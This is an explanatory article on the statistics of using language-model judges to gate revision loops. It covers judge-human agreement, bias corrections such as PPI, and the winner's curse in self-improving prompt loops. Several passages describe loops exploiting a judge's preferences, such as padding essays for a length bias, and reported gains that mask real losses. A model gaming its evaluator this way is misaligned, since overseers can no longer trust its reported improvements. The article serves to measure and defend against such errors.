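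The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95 per cent of the repetitions. With three ratings per item, the margin lets the judge increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha must be above 0.56. The repetitions make sure that it exceeds 0.56 by more than sampling error.

Omar and colleagues checked the method on simulated data, where they knew whether the judge was more accurate than the people. It accepted 88 per cent of the judges that were better than the people with 100 items, and 98 per cent with 200 items. It accepted fewer than 5 per cent of the worse judges. When everyone rated every item, so that both tests could run, the method detected more good judges than the Alternative Annotator Test at the same rate of false acceptances.

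They then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Models that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111 items to pass. That median leaves out the judges that failed, so 100 items is a reasonable first sample but may not give a clear answer.

The results depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed when rating sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none did on a dataset about persuasion, where the human panel had an alpha of 0.31 and no mixed panel exceeded 0.18. A developer whose loop writes persuasive essays can't assume that a judge's success on other tasks will carry over.

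One dataset had correct answers as well as human ratings. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the method, though the task was to name the object in a small picture, which human raters did with 94 per cent accuracy.

If people hardly agree with one another, even a judge that answers at random can pass the test. In the simulations, this began to happen once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below 0.2. The test also cannot detect a mistake that the judge shares with the raters, such as believing an invented statistic.

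### How well people agree with one another

Human agreement varies widely between tasks. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people marking Linux exams had an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical scores. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three people with a background in tax law had a correlation of only 0.37 when grading statements. A judge that agreed moderately well with people would be a poor substitute for the exam markers but perhaps a good one for the tax graders.

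Several evaluations have therefore measured both kinds of agreement. In *GDPval* (2025), experts spent over an hour on each comparison of professional work, without knowing who or what had produced it. *MKA* (2026) also covers professional tasks, but its raters checked objective requirements, such as whether a calculated value was right. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared percentage scores for answers to business questions. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) had two people check an automated grader's decisions about whether answers were correct.

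| Evaluation | Measure | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Same preference | 66% | 71% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
| Philipp and colleagues | Kappa with the majority | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| *MeditronFO* | Macro F1 on HealthBench | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | Same grade, random sample | 92.9% | 92.7% |
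| *MKA* | Same verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The rows use different measures, so only the two figures within a row can be compared. The smallest gap is not always the best result. The judge in *MKA* scores 3.6 points below people but makes far fewer errors than the judge in *GDPval*.

HealthBench has the largest set of expert labels here, with 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The benchmark scores a judge by macro F1, which is the average of one score for "met" and another for "not met". Each score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of such cases it finds. This penalises a judge that always gives the more common answer. About 77 per cent of the labels are "met", so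 a judge that always returned "met" would agree with 77 per cent of them but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench judge, scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reported 0.707 from an October 2026 check on a sample of 3,000 cases. *MeditronFO* reported 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians, each of whom was compared with the other physicians who had graded the same case. Gemma-4-31B therefore agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another.

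### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than two human raters can agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other, because both raters' mistakes lower the agreement between them. Suppose two raters each give the right yes-or-no answer 80 per cent of the time, and all errors are independent. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with either rater 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time, and a perfect judge does so 80 per cent of the time.

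Averaging removes some of the raters' noise too. The graders in *SteuerLLM* all agreed on only 3 of 20 statements, but the judge's scores for 59 statements had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graders' average. The two results use different measures and partly different samples, so they don't show that the judge was better than a typical grader.

Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two individuals makes the judge look better than it should. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the majority of ten physicians, while the average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. Comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine gives 0.71, slightly higher than the judge's kappa. Each physician is left out of the majority for this comparison because people match a consensus more closely when their own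 vote helped to form it. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians had an F1 of 0.756 with each other but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final labels that a review group settled on.

Better labelling can also raise human agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or left out information, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation, so fixing it would raise agreement only slightly.

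### Choosing between a draft and its revision

All the comparisons in the table involve texts from many different tasks, but a gate has to choose between two versions of one text. Invented scores for four essays show how a judge can do very well at comparing texts from different tasks and no better than chance at choosing between two versions of the same text.

| | People: incumbent | People: candidate | Judge: incumbent | Judge: candidate | Result |
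|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Essay A** | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Rejects an improvement |
| **Essay B** | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Rejects a worse version |
| **Essay C** | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | Accepts a worse version |
| **Essay D** | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | Accepts an improvement |

Across the eight texts, the judge's rank correlation with people is 0.95, its mean absolute error is a quarter of a point and its bias is zero. As a gate, however, it makes the right decision in only two of four cases. The correlation is high because the judge correctly scores essay D above essay A, but the loop never has to choose between them. From incumbent to candidate, people's scores change by +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, while the judge's change by −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. The correlation between these changes is zero.

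Even strong judges often disagree about small differences. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested three of them on pairs of health answers in an experiment that inserted errors into the text. Each judge's grades gave a win, a tie or a loss for every pair. All three judges agreed on 37.6 per cent of pairs, exactly two agreed on 53.6 per cent, and all three differed on 8.8 per cent. The comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

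People find borderline cases harder too. In the LongMemEval check, adding specially selected cases to the random sample lowered agreement between the two people from 92.7 to 85.8 per cent, and between the first person and the judge from 92.9 to 86.6 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Some of that pattern is automatic, because they measured an answer's quality by the same votes, but the pattern was weaker, not absent, when they left out the vote they were trying to predict.

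The most useful figure for a gate is therefore its accuracy on incumbent–candidate pairs from real runs, measured against the majority vote of several raters. It helps to report accuracy separately for pairs on which the raters were unanimous and pairs on which they split. Asking the judge several times may also identify close calls. In *Edit Recommendation*, the judge voted three times on each item and agreed with the annotator on 95 per cent of items where its votes were unanimous, but on only two of the four where they were not, though four items are too few to establish a pattern.

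Close pairs also need a larger sample, because the judge may be only slightly better than chance on them. If it picks the right version in 58 of 100 pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 68 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Omar and colleagues' test can be used on the same pairs if the raters agree well enough with one another. If the raters' alpha is below 0.2, the developer should first try a narrower question, such as which version answers the delivery objection better, or give the raters more context.

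## Correcting the judge's scores with a small set of human labels

Even a judge that often disagrees with people can help measure how well a loop is doing if the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a loop revises 1,200 essays on different topics, and the developer wants to report the share that people would call good enough to use (the true rate). The judge gives every essay a yes or a no. People label a random 200 essays, which form the calibration set. The other 1,000 have only the judge's verdicts and form the test set.

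### The correction for a yes-or-no judge

Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The judge accepts a share *s* of the good essays and a share 1 − *c* of the bad ones, so its acceptance rate *a* is

*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*a* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1).

If the judge accepts 70 per cent of the essays in round one, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true share of good essays is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 67 per cent. As a check, about 667 of the 1,000 essays are good, and the judge accepts 600 of them. It also accepts 100 of the 333 bad ones, which brings the total to 700, or 70 per cent.

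With these error rates, the raw acceptance rate overstates the true rate when fewer than 75 per cent of the essays are good. When more than 75 per cent are good, it understates the true rate because the judge wrongly rejects more essays than it wrongly accepts.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. The formula also works for win rates, where *p* is the share of candidates that people would prefer to the incumbent.

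### Two sources of uncertainty

The acceptance rate comes from a sample of essays, and so do the sensitivity and specificity. A confidence interval has to allow for both samples. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *p*)² *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²,

where *n* is the size of the test set, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good essays in the calibration set.

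If 133 of the 200 labelled essays are good and 67 are bad, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 57 to 76 per cent. An interval calculated from the judge's verdicts alone would run from 67 to 73 per cent, but it is narrower only because it leaves out the judge's errors. Running the judge on more essays doesn't help much, because about three-quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set. Even an unlimited test set would leave a margin of 8 points either way.

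Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Their corrected intervals, adjusted slightly for small samples, contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. Intervals based on the raw acceptance rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

The developer could also ignore the judge and use the 200 human labels directly. That gives 67 per cent plus or minus 6.5 points, a narrower interval than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues show that, with equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited test set, the correction can do better than human labels alone only if both are above about 85 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, it does better only when the true rate is between about 17 and 83 per cent.

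None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The formula is therefore most attractive when the labels already exist, perhaps from an earlier round, but reusing labels has risks.

### Reusing old labels in a later round

The correction still works if the share of good essays changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a loop, specificity may fall because the generator keeps revising towards whatever the judge accepts.

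| | Round one | Later round, same error rates | Later round, lower specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance rate** | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Specificity** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **True rate** | 67% | 92% | 50% |

A developer who uses the round-one calibration will report 92 per cent in both later cases. If specificity has fallen to 0.2, the loop has made the essays worse, and the developer will report a gain of 25 points instead of a loss of 17. The judge accepts 85 per cent in both cases, so the developer needs new human labels to tell which one applies.

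Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error from using another system's calibration. Applied to rounds of a loop, the formula is

error = (*p* × change in sensitivity − (1 − *p*) × change in specificity) ÷ (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1).

Here *p* is the true rate in the later round. In the example, the error is (0 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.6, or 42 points, which is the gap between 92 and 50. A fall in specificity raises the estimate, and a fall in sensitivity lowers it, so the two can partly cancel out.

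Sometimes the old calibration produces an impossible result. If the judge accepted 95 per cent of the essays, the formula would put the true rate at 108 per cent. A small excess could be sampling error, but a large one means that the error rates have changed. Software that caps the result at 100 per cent would hide the excess.

### When the denominator is close to zero

The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad work equally often. In the later round with a specificity of 0.2, J is 0.1, so the correction multiplies any error in the acceptance rate by ten. An acceptance rate of 84 per cent gives an estimated true rate of 40 per cent, and one of 86 per cent gives 60. An error in specificity can change the result even more. At an acceptance rate of 85 per cent, estimating specificity as 0.15 instead of 0.20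 gives a true rate of zero, while estimating it as 0.25 gives 67 per cent.

Collecting new labels doesn't make the formula useful here. With a new calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad essays, the interval would run from 0 to 100 per cent. A random sample of 200 human labels, used without the judge, would give an estimate of 50 per cent, plus or minus 7 points.

### Comparing two systems with one calibration set

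Fiedler tested shared calibration on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human labels. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

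| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| **True difference** | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| **Raw judge verdicts** | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| **Corrected, Qwen's calibration for both** | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| **Corrected, separate calibration** | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, the shared correction was worse than no correction and gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. The judge accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. Because the formula used Qwen's figure for both models, it counted the additional correct answers rejected for Gemma as mistakes. Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoided this error but needed twice as many labels. The resulting interval was also too wide to be useful, because J for Gemma was only 0.09.

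The maths result is more worrying for a developer who relies on diagnostics. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, so sharing the calibration looked defensible. But the shared calibration gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were nearly equal. Two late rounds of a loop are likely to be just as close in quality.

Fiedler recommends reporting:

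- whether the results are raw or corrected, and by which method
- the size of the calibration set, and whether the compared systems share it
- confidence intervals, and which sources of randomness they cover
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals
- for a comparison, the difference in J between the systems, with an interval

If J is low or differs between the systems, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result. In a loop, these figures should come from the rounds being compared.

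Changes in sensitivity and specificity need separate checks because they can cancel out in J. If sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6, J stays at 0.6, but the old calibration overstates the true rate by 17 percentage points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It estimates the judge's average error from the labelled items and removes it from the average over the rest:

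estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled items.

The correction works for numerical scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 essays an average of 7.1 out of 10, and a person and the judge both score five more.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.4 |
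| **Judge** | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 |
| **Difference** | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1.0 |

The estimate is 7.1 − 1.0 = 6.1. This is lower than the person's average of 6.4 because the five labelled essays seem to be slightly better than the rest, judging by their scores of 7.4 against 7.1.

Five labels are too few in practice. The software that Arawjo (2026) describes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* requires at least 15, and the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) become noticeably less accurate below 20.

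A later version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled items − judge's average on the labelled items).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the human average alone. The best λ is larger when the judge's scores track the human scores more closely, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than the human average, but the developer has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

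In the round-one example, with 200 labelled essays and 1,000 others, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | 95% margin around the true rate |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | ±9.6 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 points |
| PPI | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±5.4 points |

The sensitivity–specificity correction does worst because it uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that 133 of those essays were good. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than this correction if the labelled items are drawn at random from the same set.

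Old labels, however, can make PPI's estimates wrong even when the judge's error rates haven't changed. In round one, the judge's acceptance rate was about 3 points too high. Subtracting 3 points from the later rate of 85 per cent gives 82 per cent, which is wrong whether the true rate is 92 or 50 per cent. To use PPI, the developer therefore needs new labels from every round they want to report.

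In Fiedler's comparison, PPI++ did better than the shared correction when it had labels for each model, using no more labels in total. It estimated Gemma's lead in maths at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9 that included the true value. In biology, it correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at +14.9 points. The true value of +4.8 was just below the interval, which ran from +5.9 to +23.7.

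The labelled items also have to resemble the ones the developer reports on. If the loop returns the highest-scoring of ten candidates, labels on ordinary candidates won't correct the inflated score of the one it returns. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for evaluation assumes that people choose what to label without looking at earlier labels. A developer who finds several bad essays on one topic and then labels more essays on that topic breaks this assumption and needs a method designed for adaptive sampling.

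### How many labels a judge saves

When the judge can score a very large number of items, the share of human labels that PPI++ saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels. The judge in the round-one example has a squared correlation of 0.38, so 62 human labels combined with many judge verdicts are about as informative as 100 human labels. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

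To measure improvement between rounds, the developer needs the correlation between the judge's changes in score and people's. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive this for comparisons of two systems and test the approach on six machine-translation datasets. The judge in the previous section's four-essay example would save about 98 per cent of the labels needed to estimate the average quality of all the drafts, but none of the labels needed to estimate how much revision had improved them, because its changes in score had no correlation with people's.

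The correction is needed even when the judge's agreement with humans is high. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when there is little random noise to hide it. If a judge slightly favours longer essays and a loop only adds padding, a test on enough raw scores will show a significant improvement.

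A simpler method can achieve much of the same saving. The developer sorts the essays into groups by judge score, has people label a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels. Suppose 600 of 1,000 essays have high scores, 300 middling and 100 low. With 100 labels available, people read 60, 30 and 10 essays from the three groups. If they accept 45, 12 and 1 of them, the estimated acceptance rate is 58 per cent. The developer uses the judge's scores only to choose which essays people read, so a biased judge makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate.

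Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this method on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. With ten score groups, adding the best fixed PPI correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent. Taking fewer labels from groups where the judge seemed confident improved the estimates in some datasets but made them worse when people's opinions in those groups varied. That is a particular risk in a loop, because the essays with the highest scores may include the ones the judge has overrated.

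### The limit on label savings

A weak judge limits how much a correction method can help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a yes-or-no judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

If the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50 per cent and no higher than the share of the model's outputs that people call good, the squared correlation is at most 0.5. In the table, people call 90 of 100 answers good, and three judges each agree with people on 90 of the 100.

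| The judge's ten mistakes | Labels saved |
|---|---|
| Accepts all 10 bad answers | None |
| Accepts 5 bad answers and rejects 5 good ones | 20% |
| Rejects 10 good answers | 44% |

The proof assumes that people label a random sample, that the method uses only the scores, without any information about the tasks, and that the developer estimates the judge's bias separately for each model. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, but only for the PPI++ estimate.

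The limit on label savings is looser if judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. In principle, sampling by groups can also save more labels than the limit allows, but it rarely did much better in Dorner and colleagues' tests on strong models.

They also measured how many human labels judges could save, using models from 2024 or earlier. On multiple-choice questions and the MT-Bench comparisons, yes-or-no judges saved fewer than half the labels except when strong models judged the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B. Newer judges may save more on particular tasks, but the proof doesn't depend on the models' age. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven newer judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena. This is consistent with modest savings, although they used the less efficient correction.

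The limit can start to apply as a loop improves the essays. In the round-one example, the judge agrees with people on 83 per cent of essays, which is higher than the 67 per cent of essays that are good, so the limit doesn't apply. If the loop raises the share of good essays to 90 per cent and the judge's error rates stay the same, agreement rises only to 88 per cent, so the limit applies. The judge's possible saving falls from 38 to 24 per cent.

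### Individual revisions

All of these methods correct an average, but they don't identify which revisions the judge wrongly accepted. In the later round, where specificity is 0.2, the judge accepts 85 of every 100 essays. A new calibration may show that only about 45 of those 85 are good, but it doesn't show which ones, because the judge gave all 85 the same verdict. The other 40 have already become incumbents, and the next round will revise them as if they were good.

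When the judge is used as a gate, the correction can give only the probability that an accepted essay is good. In that round the probability is 53 per cent, and without more information it is the same for all 85 accepted essays. To find the bad ones, someone has to read the essays or run a check that doesn't share the judge's errors. If the loop is revising a single essay, the developer has no average to correct, and a person's verdict on that essay is more useful than any adjustment to its score.

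## Why the winning revision's score overstates the gain

Suppose a loop writes four revisions of an essay, and each deserves 6 out of 10. The judge's scores are right on average but vary at random by about a point. If the loop picks the revision with the highest score, that score will average about 7, because the highest score is usually one that erred upward. This is called the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the scorer is unbiased.

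A judge's systematic preference causes a different error. If the judge scores the winner again, a lucky score tends to fall back towards 6, but a half-point bonus for length is added every time. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found preferences of this kind when judges without reference answers picked the best of 16 programs. Whether the winners' scores were too high or too low depended on whether the prompt told the judge to be strict or lenient, even though the programs and the unit tests that determined their correctness stayed the same. Random scoring errors would not depend on the prompt's wording in this way. A loop can also exploit a preference over many rounds.

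### The size of the overstatement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for a loop that compares several candidates with the incumbent and picks the one with the largest measured gain:

average overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ + *E*[*c*]

- *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true quality.
- *e* is the spread of the random error in each candidate's score.
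- σ = √(*s*² + *e*²) is the spread of the measured scores.
- *h*² = *s*² ÷ σ² is the share of the measured variation that is real.
- κ is the average of the highest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, where *K* is the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.
- *E*[*c*] is the average of an error that all the candidates share because the loop compares them with the same incumbent. It is zero if the loop scores everything on fresh items.

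Suppose four candidates have a true spread of 2 points and noise of 4 points. Then σ is √20, or 4.47, and *h*² is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. The winner scores 4.47 × 1.03 = 4.6 points above the candidates' average. Only a fifth of that lead, 0.9 points, is real, and the other 3.7 points are luck.

| Candidates | Noise | Winner's measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
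| 16 | 4 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Writing 16 candidates instead of four adds 0.7 points of real quality and 2.6 points of overstatement. Halving the noise, which takes about four times as many test items, gives nearly the same real lead with far less overstatement.

The winner's real lead of 0.9 points is over the average candidate, not the incumbent. If the average candidate is 3 points worse than the incumbent, then on average the winner will score 1.6 points above the incumbent but actually be 2.1 points worse.

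The formula applies to the winner before the loop decides whether to accept it. Accepted candidates can be even more overrated, because one that is worse than the incumbent is accepted only when noise makes it look better. If a loop tests a single candidate that is 4 points worse than the incumbent, and the noise is 4 points, it accepts that candidate about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases the measured gain is 6.1 points too high on average.

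### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the formula on loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving the school maths problems in GSM8K. In each round the model received four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions. The loop kept the best new instruction if it scored higher than the current one, and it used the same selection items in every round. Hu and Tang measured each instruction's true accuracy on 600 other items that the loop never used.

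In some runs, the researchers scored every rewrite on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites improved on the incumbent. With 16 selection items, between 1 and 51 per cent of the winner's measured lead over the other candidates was real. The formula predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points across all set sizes. It overestimated the share when a few rewrites were disastrous, because it treats quality as normally distributed.

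The main study followed a plan written in advance, with eight runs for each of four combinations of model and task. The final instruction's selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC. The real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The gain did not clearly rise on GSM8K, where no loop gained much.

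Those models date from 2024, but a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same problem when it started with an already competent instruction, as many real loops do. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

### Prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested two widely used programs for improving prompts. GEPA rewrites a prompt after examining its failures and builds a pool of versions. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Both return the version with the best validation score. The table shows average gains in percentage points over five runs, with GEPA limited to 1,000 evaluations.

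| | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GEPA, TREC** | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| **GEPA, Banking77** | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| **GEPA, GSM8K** | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| **MIPROv2, TREC** | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| **MIPROv2, Banking77** | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The larger validation set nearly doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but did not help GEPA. Checking each prompt on 256 items used up GEPA's budget after about three candidates, so it measured each prompt more accurately but tried far fewer. Even when GEPA ran for 2,250 evaluations, the larger set brought no clear benefit. These figures don't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

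*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gaps for 11 open models on maths and law questions. The paper proposes SIREN, a way of reporting results after a search ends. SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a new set of items in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to measure accuracy. On average, the winning prompt's score on the full set was 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value.

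Luck explains only part of that gap. SIREN estimates the accuracy of a weighted mix of the prompts, and in these experiments a prompt that scored 5 points higher got only about 5 per cent more weight, so the winner may really have been better than the mix. SIREN also doesn't help decide which revisions to accept during a run.

### Using the same items in every round

When a loop reuses the same questions to choose between instructions, the current instruction keeps a score that was raised by luck. Suppose an instruction that would get 70 per cent of all questions right answers 13 of 16 correctly, or 81 per cent. A candidate that would get 75 per cent right can replace it only by answering at least 14 of the same 16 correctly. If the two instructions' answers are unrelated, the candidate has about a 20 per cent chance of doing so.

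Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It can block real improvements, but it also blocks harmful candidates that need luck to win. Their results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. With 16 items, the model predicted that gains over an incumbent would be overstated by 9.7 points if the items were fresh. The actual overstatement was 5.2 points on items that had already been used to choose the incumbent.

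The errors still add up, because each new incumbent has to beat an already inflated score. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after round ten, relative to any error in the starting instruction's score. With 256 items, the average after round ten was only 1.7 points.

Drawing new items every round stops the loop from carrying a lucky score forward, but it also means later revisions no longer have to beat that score. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items and three runs. The loops accepted 33 revisions instead of 16, and their real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

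### Statistical acceptance tests

Greedy acceptance, the keep-if-better rule, accepts any measured gain, however small. A paired test uses only the items where the candidate and the incumbent get different results, and calculates how often chance would produce such a split. If the two versions are equally good, each of these items is like a coin toss. With eight such items, the candidate would win at least five about 36 per cent of the time, but all eight only 0.4 per cent of the time. Greedy acceptance would accept a candidate that won five or all eight, while a McNemar test, the standard test of this kind, would accept only one that won all eight.

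*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a paired test that can stop early. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the candidate at each item where the versions differ, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so the loop can check after every item without raising the risk of a false acceptance.

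The 5% limit on accepting a useless candidate applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept five on average. The limit also assumes that the loop chooses the candidate before seeing its results and tests it on fresh items. It doesn't hold if the loop first picks the best of four candidates by their results, or if it reuses items.

Select-then-confirm deals with the first problem by choosing the best candidate on half the items and accepting it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. This leaves fewer items for each decision, and if the loop reuses the same halves, it can again accept candidates that scored well by luck.

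### Evidence for and against stricter rules

Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 per cent of them brought no gain on separate items. PACE made only the real improvement in all five runs. However, an ordinary paired test did equally well, and PACE's lead over greedy acceptance in final accuracy was either zero or small enough to be due to chance. When the harmful instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

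Greedy acceptance did worse when no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. It accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run, and accuracy hardly changed.

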